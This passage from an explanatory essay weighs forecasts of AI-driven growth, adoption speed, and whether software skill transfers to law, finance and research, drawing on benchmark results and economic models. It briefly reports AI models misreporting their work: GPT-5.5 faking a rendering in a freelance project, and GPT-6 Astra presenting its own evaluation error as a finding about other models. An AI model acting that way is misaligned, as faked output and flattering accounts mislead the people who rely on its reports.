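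Suppose AI can do a fraction a of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changes. Output then rises to 1/(1 − a) times its starting level. If all the workers AI replaced moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise to 1/(1 − a)² times its starting level. This simple calculation leaves out buildings and machines.

| Share of tasks AI can do without limit | Output if people stay where they are | Output if displaced people do the remaining tasks |
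|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One third | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

If software made up 2% of the economy, an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer at first. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so Jones writes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, and he expects the large gains to come late.

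The result matters for superintelligence because the definition of superintelligence leaves out physical work. If tasks people can do from a computer accounted for a third of all costs (an invented figure), AI that did all of them perfectly would raise output to between 1.5 and 2.25 times its starting level. The larger gain, spread over ten years, would be growth of about 8% a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but growth would not keep accelerating unless AI also took over physical work or made the remaining workers more productive.

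The value of σ makes a large difference. Erdil and Barnett cite Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, unlimited amounts of half the tasks would raise output about fivefold instead of twofold, if workers did not move between tasks. If the same value applied to thinking and experiments in AI research, they argue, a software explosion would fade before making AI even ten times more efficient. They know of no good estimate for AI research. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no ceiling.

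Jones and Tonetti studied key sectors of the US economy to find out how automation has affected growth. At any given task, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automating a task therefore keeps raising productivity for years, because the machines keep improving. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists.

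Their simulations of the future are slow by the standards of AI forecasters. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from the paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Annual growth rises to 13% by 2040 in the economists' much faster "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario, named after the long-running trend of rapid improvement in computer chips. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones allows and, mainly for that reason, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

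The weak-link equation is compatible with either forecast. It gives the effect of automating a certain share of tasks, but forecasters still have to estimate how fast that share will rise. Data on tractors and welding robots can't show how quickly AI would take over new tasks if it could learn them by itself. Jones and Tonetti assume that the next tasks to be automated are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. If AI companies instead automate tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as coding, early automation may remove fewer of the costly weak links.

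Slow growth in output could also hide large benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts Jones's conclusion about growth but adds that discussions of AI give health too little attention. A cure for a common cancer might matter far more to people than its effect on national output would suggest.

### From a method to changed institutions

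Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks after *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread in the way that other general-purpose technologies did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which both men reviewed in draft, describes the four stages they have in mind:

- **Invention.** Researchers find a new method, such as a better way to train models.
- **Innovation.** Companies turn the method into products that do something useful.
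- **Adoption.** People and firms start using the products.
- **Diffusion.** Firms, professions and governments change their routines, structures and laws to make full use of them.

In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan illustrates these stages with large language models, an AI code editor, individuals creating simple apps, and extreme personalisation. Automated AI research would speed up invention and perhaps innovation, but adoption and diffusion depend on other people.

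Safety is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect those people to move slowly. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit another crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will fail in use. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce caution in these fields, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should.

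Liability has a similar effect without any new law. A doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice may face a malpractice claim, so the risk falls on the person who relies on the AI. Companies also worry about lawsuits and public backlash when they replace a process that works well enough.

Reorganisation often requires many people to act together. A later guide to this position, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. The guide also reports that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or another outside constraint holds up the slow parts. In legal services, the gains may partly cancel out, because neither side in a dispute is better off if both can produce twice as many documents.

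The two authors found that learning was slow in self-driving cars, and they expect the same wherever knowledge requires trials on people or organisations, from drug testing to economic policy. They think societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and shouldn't let them.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think these delays depend on how good the AI is. In the guide, they write that recursive self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise separates faster model improvement from effects on society, and suggests that better capabilities would remove fewer of the barriers than people often assume.

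In a footnote to the guide, the two authors acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. This less certain position is easier to defend than the one in the main text, because although better design can't shorten a legal waiting period, it could produce an AI that makes fewer mistakes, and fear of mistakes is behind several of the delays.

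Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is also partly a recommendation. They want people to stay in charge of what AI does, and they predict that market forces will mostly bring this about, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Second Thoughts concludes that their essay amounts to a prediction that no fast path leads to extremely general AI, and a choice to keep human supervision and other safeguards. The forecast could therefore fail because companies or governments chose differently, even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the technology.

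### People who don't wait

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract, pay for installation and train its staff, while a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a question into a chatbot. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

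Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives a very different figure, from a survey by the American Medical Association. About 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. A majority used AI in some way, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The two results needn't conflict, since "clinical decisions" can cover anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment. Neither result shows how often the AI's answer changed what the doctor did.

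AI Futures Project also argues that the only users who matter for its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and start using their latest models almost at once. This is a good answer to Narayanan and Kapoor for AI research, because the delays they describe barely apply inside an AI company.

This answer is weaker for everything that comes afterwards. The group expects superintelligent AI to help overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The AI would already need to be very good at politics and administration to do that, so the reply relies on research skill carrying over to other work. The reply is also incomplete without some account of how hard the later steps are. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by the researchers JS Denain and Anson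 Ho that predictions about advanced technology often rest entirely on how capable AI will be, with no serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build. They suggest working out designs in advance, with explicit assumptions about what AI can do.

New firms might avoid much of the delay by starting with AI instead of adapting to it. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws could outcompete more careful rivals. It also cites Patel's suggestion that Google might one day make a million copies of an AI equivalent of its star engineers, with the same judgement and unwritten knowledge. A firm of such copies would have no staff to retrain and no old departments to merge, and its members could share information far more easily than people do.

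An accountancy firm run entirely by AI could skip the years that an established firm might spend redesigning its work, and it could charge much less. But it would still need a licence to audit companies, insurance against its mistakes, and clients willing to trust it with their books. Those clients would also need someone they could sue over errors. In advertising or software, which have few such requirements, an AI-run firm might take over a market quickly. In banking or medicine, it would still face legal delays, though it would avoid the organisational ones.

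The slow-adoption argument doesn't apply to attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that someone who wants to cause harm doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption. Their reassurance about misuse depends on a separate argument that society can strengthen its defences. Jones makes the related point that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it had much effect on economic growth.

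### What adoption figures measure

Both sides say current data supports them. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this disagreement to people confusing deployment, which makes a product available, with diffusion, which changes how people work. An AI company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million, so the early rush of curious users was a poor guide to later growth.

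The guide also reports that almost a year after OpenAI first released models that "think" before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. This supports the claim that people are slow to use tools they already have, but it also shows that a product change can sometimes remove the delay without people changing their habits.

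According to Second Thoughts, an August 2024 survey showed that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of hours gives 25% for each assisted hour. At that rate, productivity would rise by 12.5% if AI assisted half of all work hours. Newer systems could raise both the gain per hour and the share of hours assisted, but we can't predict either from this survey because it covers light use of 2024 chatbots.

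AI Futures Project gives figures only for how many people use AI. In one survey, the share of legal professionals using it rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In others, 62% of programmers used it to help write code, and 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. These surveys date from 2024 and 2025, and the group expects every figure to rise. They are good evidence against the idea that professionals will refuse to use AI, but they count a lawyer who edits one email a week with it the same as a lawyer who drafts every contract with it.

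Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Assuming both figures apply to the same projects, Amdahl's law would explain the gap if coding had taken up about 36% of the work and nothing else got faster. Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build could easily account for the rest of the work. But some of the extra code may also have been of little use, which we can't tell from the two percentages. The gap would shrink if later systems took over the other steps, so it reflects the current division of labour rather than a permanent limit.

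Demonstrations by AI companies are even weaker evidence about ordinary use. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found in Google's own account that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google released neither the prompt nor the code, so nobody else could check how much the agents had copied. The researchers still count the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help. It is weaker evidence that a company could use the result.

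National statistics showed little sign of disruption at about the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who noted that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. This counts against claims that AI had already displaced workers on a large scale. But national averages can hide losses in smaller groups, such as people looking for their first job, and they shift only after firms change how they work. An AI company could automate most of its research without visibly affecting these averages.

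Revenue suggests the opposite. AI Futures Project suggests that the amount people will pay for AI might be the simplest measure of how much it matters to them, and describes that spending as growing at a historically fast pace. Payment is better evidence of value than a free account, because a customer who keeps paying presumably gets something in return. But a firm may buy AI because it fears falling behind, and a few heavy users, such as software companies, can account for much of the total. Sales also grow when existing customers use more, so a steep rise needn't mean that AI has spread to new kinds of work.

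Erdil and Barnett also argue that revenue helps determine how fast AI improves. They expect progress to come mainly from building more computing infrastructure and less from AI research, and they advise AI companies that automating everyday office tasks will be more profitable than building a model that thinks like a Nobel laureate. If they are right, income from automating spreadsheet work and customer service will pay for much of the computing power that later makes AI capable of research.

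## Does skill in software carry over to other work?

AI models got better at law, finance, design and science in the same years that they got better at software. This is what you would expect if Greenblatt is right that an AI able to replace the best AI researchers would be good at most other cognitive work. It is also consistent with Reed's view, because AI companies were training their models on many of those fields at the same time. Premise 3 depends on how much of the improvement in other fields came from skill in software and AI research, and how much required separate training.

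### What would count as evidence

A researcher could test on a small scale whether coding skill carries over by training one of two copies of a model further on code alone, then giving both the same legal work. If the copy with extra coding training wrote better contracts, some skill must have carried over. Outsiders usually see only the scores of finished models, which rise together across different kinds of work whether or not skill carries over.

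Suppose one company trains its models only on code, and with each release they gain 10 points in coding and, because the skill carries over, 5 in law. At a second company, coding skill doesn't carry over to law, but the company trains its models on both subjects and they make the same gains. The two companies' scores are identical, and coding and law are perfectly correlated in both. The scores would differ only if the second company stopped its legal training, or if someone tested both companies' models in a field that neither had trained for.

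Scores also correlate because larger models trained on more text tend to improve at most things people have written about. This isn't transfer from software, but automated researchers could produce the same effect by finding a better way to train models. Davidson and Houlden expect a software intelligence explosion to bring broad gains largely because past growth in effective compute did.

The informative cases are therefore controlled training experiments, tests on work that companies probably didn't train their models for, and models that are good at one kind of work but not another. Companies say little about what they train on, so it's hard to be sure which work they left out.

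### METR's comparison of fields

In July 2025, METR checked whether the growth it had measured in software was peculiar to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* drew on nine existing benchmarks and their published scores instead of running new tests. For most of them, METR assumed that a model's chance of success depends on task length as follows:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

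Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For benchmarks with only a published overall score, METR assumed a β of about 0.6 and searched for the h that would produce that score. With this β, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. METR also adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

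| Kind of work | 50% time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's software, which METR analysed by another method) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Computer use was far behind, but it was improving at about the same rate. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each, and METR also put computer use about two years behind. Some of the gap may have come from poor mouse control. The OSWorld paper, which tests models on operating ordinary programs, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures examined. METR notes that this might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models could read the underlying structure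 of each web page.

Exponential growth in many fields doesn't show that skill transfers between them, because each field can evidently improve steadily without shared skill as long as a company keeps working on the problem. Tesla's driving software, a separate system from the language models in the other tests, also improved exponentially, though more slowly.

The horizon also makes sense only where longer tasks are harder. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it, and questions about long videos were barely harder than questions about short ones. METR also warns that people may build benchmarks mainly for fields where progress is about to happen, which would make growth look more uniform than it is. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were almost absent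 from the study.

### Where those fields stand now

The best AI models now perform too well on software tasks for METR to measure them reliably. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's present tasks. Those tasks still come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In MirrorCode, a harder coding test, models have weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch. By July 2026 the best model had scored 56%, according to Epoch AI.

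OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, the company's main model of September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Computer use has also improved. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

We can't tell from these computer-use scores whether the two-year lag has closed, because OSWorld 2.0 is a newer test than the one METR used and the 40 minutes are the model's working time, not a person's. If the lag has stayed at two years, computer use won't reach the 100-minute horizon that software had in March 2025 until March 2027. We could check this with a test that has human completion times for each task.

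### One number for general ability

Statisticians who find that many test scores rise and fall together often explain them with a common factor, a single hidden quantity that influences them all. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Cunningham and colleagues used to measure AI capability, is a model of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, give each AI model one number for capability, C, and each benchmark one number for difficulty, D. In its simplest form, the expected score is

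score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a(C − D) is 1, it scores 73%, and if it is 3, it scores 95%. Because each benchmark has its own difficulty, the method can compare two models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. The paper combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

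One number per model gives a sensible ranking, so a common factor describes past scores fairly well. But the single factor is an assumption of the method, and Ho and colleagues call it over-simplified. The scores also cover years in which almost everything improved, and abilities that improve over the same period can produce a strong common factor even if gains in one don't cause gains in another. For example, height and vocabulary would produce one if you measured the same children from age 4 to age 14.

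Comparing models released at the same time is more informative, because the general upward trend affects them equally. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compares two models released in September 2026 on tests run under similar conditions. Astra ranks slightly higher on the ECI.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench Science) | 64.6% | 52.6% |
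| Business processes (AutomationBench) | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Coding (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.0) | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| Expert questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 57.2% | 65.0% |

If a single factor determined capability, the more capable model should have the higher expected score on every test. Astra leads by 12 points in scientific research but trails by 8 on expert questions, and a single factor can't explain both gaps, though differences in settings may account for some of this. The two models' coding scores are almost equal, so general coding skill probably doesn't explain their difference in science.

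The index fits people even less well. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on tests like GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single ranking can't put people above the models on one test and below them on the other, so the post uses four separate skills.

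The leftover differences matter for forecasts that convert research ability into general ability, because a common factor estimated from past models partly reflects how companies divided training between subjects. If automated researchers concentrated on improving AI research, coding scores could stop predicting performance in other subjects as well as they did before.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

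Three studies from 2025 come closer to the experiment with two copies of a model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small public model, on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general ability. The study also compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those with strong mathematics results had not carried the gains over to other fields.

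For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems in six subjects. Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other subjects, but they didn't improve much at logic puzzles, simulation or questions about tables until they were trained on those subjects directly. Mathematics, code and science appear far more often in the text used early in training, so training on other subjects may have helped the models use knowledge they already had.

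In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also trained models on one subject at a time. The gains were large on similar tasks but inconsistent on others, and could disappear when a task required a different pattern of reasoning.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models some general habits, such as working through a problem in steps. They also suggest that those habits help most where a model's training data covered the subject well. Law and medicine might benefit from better research skill more than Reed expects, because both have enormous literatures. Designing a drone or running a particular factory might benefit much less.

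The experiments used small models and short exercises with checkable answers, so they don't show how spending a billion dollars on coding practice would affect a model's handling of a six-month lawsuit. Transfer may get stronger as training becomes larger and more varied, which Mechanize appears to expect from its environments.

### Professional work with the facts supplied

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models on ordinary professional work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the tasks came from 44 occupations in nine sectors, and that expert graders compared the results without knowing which were human. OpenAI's own models went from winning about 10% of comparisons to about 35% in a year, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched people. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* explains that professionals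 with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks that would take an expert four to seven hours. The models lost mainly because they formatted their work badly or didn't follow the instructions exactly.

Companies can train models to avoid that kind of failure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) says that OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. By OpenAI's own figures, the model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up test. OpenAI also says that Astra for Law, a version it configured for lawyers, beat the general model on a legal benchmark. Such gains don't require transfer from software, and you would expect them if companies improve one kind of work at a time.

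Yet the improvement seems too broad for that to be the whole explanation. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) are evaluating models on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's occupational categories. In over 17,000 assessments by people who do those jobs, they found rapid improvement across a wide range of tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Any one company is unlikely to have built separate training for 3,000 tasks. Related tasks must draw on many of the same abilities, but these could be general reading and writing abilities that owe little to code.

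### Professional work with the facts missing

GDPval gave a model every necessary detail in the prompt. In newer tests, the model has to find those details, and scores are much lower. One of these tests, GDPx, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance, biology, law and AI research. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which a model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. When GDPx launched on 2 November 2026, the best model completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

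A year earlier, models had come close to experts on GDPval, which also included legal and financial work. They presumably didn't get worse at law after that, so their scores seem to depend less on the field than on the specific task within it. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so a low score doesn't always mean a lack of ability.

Other tests had similar results. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks in AA-Briefcase, where the facts needed are scattered across emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The College Fix's *Far from human-level* reports that every leading agent, including Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest level of Agents' Last Exam. That test, from the University of California, Berkeley,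 has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), an update from later in November, provides some of the more direct evidence on software. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering. If skill in software were the source of skill elsewhere, the best all-round model should be good at software. The test has only 206 tasks, or about 19 per field, so the result for any one field could easily change with a different selection of tasks. Still, it suggests that ability in other fields can exceed ability in software.

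### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that clients paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 completed projects from Upwork, including architectural drawings, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects took people an average of 29 hours each, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

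The best model succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025. Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, almost twice the score of the next-best model.

Some of the improvement came from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and controls what it sees and keeps in memory. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the July version, which offered more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. People judge the work because an AI judge can miss the same things as an AI worker. For example, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering in one project, and a judge could discover this only by opening the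 3D model.

The freelance results agree surprisingly well with the ECI. Epoch AI reported that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166 on the index in October 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. On the Remote Labor Index, Argon completed 17.1% of projects and Fable 5.1 completed 17.9%, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for Astra. Four models are too few to prove much, but a general index built from benchmarks put the two pairs in the right order for work as different as logos and sound effects.

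Fable 5.2 then scored far higher than the others. In log-odds, the scale on which the ECI's curves become straight lines, its gain over Fable 5.1 was more than half the total gain from October 2025 to Fable 5.1. The score doesn't show whether Anthropic made the model better in general or trained it heavily on this kind of project.

The types of project that succeed don't suggest that coding skill explains success in other work. Welingelichte Kringen lists audio, images, reports and finding data as the strongest areas, and adds that programming projects often go wrong. If coding skill explained the other successes, we would expect programming to be among the strongest areas too. However, Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* points out that the organisers chose projects whose results people can judge by eye. The programming projects may therefore depend on visual design more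 than most software does.

### Work at a research organisation

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which is close to AI research. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, one researcher gave AI agents a few of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch then gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees.

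*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that depended on judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was evaluating too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

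Epoch dropped one task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the average score down, so a flat score on such a test can hide progress.

Hong (2026) tested six newer models on Epoch's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November. None met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the ECI. The standard is demanding, and a model could have improved a lot without meeting it, but it is the right one for deciding whether anyone can stop checking the work.

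These results don't clearly support either side of the transfer argument. The models' weak points, such as planning a useful experiment and noticing that a result is an error, are part of AI research. Performance was also uneven in OpenAI's own laboratory. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing the code that runs finished models. The tasks may not have been equally hard, but all of them belong to AI research, and the lowest figure is for writing software.

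So skill spreads unevenly even within the field where companies have the most data and the strongest incentives. This also means that nobody has yet properly tested Greenblatt's claim, which is about an AI that could replace the best researchers. Today's models fall short of that in the same kind of judgement that they lack in other professions. If a company fixed this weakness for research, the fix might also help with law and management, as Lifland expects. But the judgement might instead turn out to be a collection of habits specific to running experiments.

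### Learning something new

Games and puzzles can test whether a model copes with something unfamiliar, which would matter more than any skill it already has. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in small interactive worlds that people can solve. The model has to explore each one and work out how to succeed. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of about 0.5% at the March launch. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

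The foundation published both figures on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with context-management features that OpenAI designed. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis* notes that OpenAI's launch chart put the 99.9% next to scores that older models achieved under less favourable conditions. Preserving a model's reasoning between steps may fairly reflect how people use the product, but only the 62.7% is comparable with earlier scores.

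Even 62.7% is a large improvement in six months. Greg Kamradt of the foundation said, in a statement OpenAI published, that Astra also used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The designers meant the worlds to be new to the model, so these results are some of the best evidence that general problem-solving has improved. They are weaker evidence that software skill caused the improvement, because companies had half a year to practise on similar puzzles.

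The harness affects scores on everyday tasks as well as puzzles. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that on ShellBench, which tests work with emails, calendars and receipts, Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Anthropic's Claude Code. A Meta model scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. An apparent difference in skill between two fields may partly reflect how well people have built the tools for each.

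Models have done less well at learning from repeated experience. Epoch's EBR-bench has them play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly to test whether they improve. By July 2026, Epoch had found little evidence that they did. This supports Patel's complaint that models retain too little from one attempt to the next, and it counts against the idea that current models could quickly learn any job they can't already do. The finding predates Astra, so it may already be out of date.

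Epoch also tracked how well models play the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*. In six months, the best models went from struggling to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. That improvement came from newer models replacing older ones, whereas EBR-bench tests whether a single model gets better by playing. An AI that improves only when its developers retrain it would not get better at an unfamiliar kind of work until they trained a new version.

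In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for this, but the model worked out how to do it from the code of two existing apps, then wrote six games. This is a good example of coding skill making a new task possible. Mollick also asked the model to start a business, and it screened 22 ideas before choosing a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. This example is less convincing, because a plausible plan isn't evidence that anyone will pay. Anthropic also claims, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that the model became better at controlling robots even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on.

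### Which results favour transfer

The best evidence for transfer is the experiments in which mathematics practice alone improved performance in other subjects, because the researchers controlled the training. The like-for-like rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores and Mollick's keyboard example also suggest transfer, but with less certainty.

Separate training better explains other results. Models improved little at logic puzzles and tables without practicing them specifically, and OpenAI improved its models' office and legal work by preparing them for it. GPT-6.2 Astra led on GDPx despite being poor at software engineering, which is hard to explain if other skills come from software. On EBR-bench, models couldn't replace such training with their own experience, at least in mid-2026.

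Both explanations fit the similar growth rates in METR's study, the common factor in the ECI, and the rising scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Epoch's real-work test doesn't distinguish between them either, because the judgement that the models lacked is useful in research and in most other professions.

For current models, premise 3 looks partly true. Skill in software seems to carry over to related work that people have written a lot about and that requires little hidden context, and to carry over less well the less a task fits that description. A forecaster who expects a future automated AI researcher to be good at nearly everything is therefore predicting that skills will carry over better than they do now, as well as continued progress.

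## From succeeding half the time to dependable work

Even where skill in software carries over to law or finance, most clients need the work to be right nearly every time. AI research can succeed despite far more failures, so companies might automate much of that research with systems too unreliable for most other jobs. Premise 4, that the work becomes reliable, could therefore come true well after premise 1.

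### Why research tolerates failure

One good idea in research can pay for many bad ones, provided that testing an idea is cheap. If attempts are independent and a check always identifies the successes, the average cost of a success is

cost per success = (a + v) / p

where a is the cost of an attempt, v the cost of checking it and p the chance that it works. Suppose an AI agent succeeds only 5% of the time, an attempt costs $10 and an automatic test costs $1. Each success then costs $220, which is trivial for a useful improvement to a model. If an expert has to spend $500 worth of time on each check, the same success costs $10,200.

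The formula leaves out the harm from failures that nobody catches. A failed experiment wastes computing time, but an uncaught dosing error can injure a patient. In a post for METR, a researcher who helped develop the time-horizon measure wrote that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, because mistakes are damaging and hard to detect.

METR studied a good example of failure-tolerant research, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. Two of the most active contributors told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised version. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8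 about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. Checking results therefore takes work even in this contest, because small improvements need repeated measurements to confirm.

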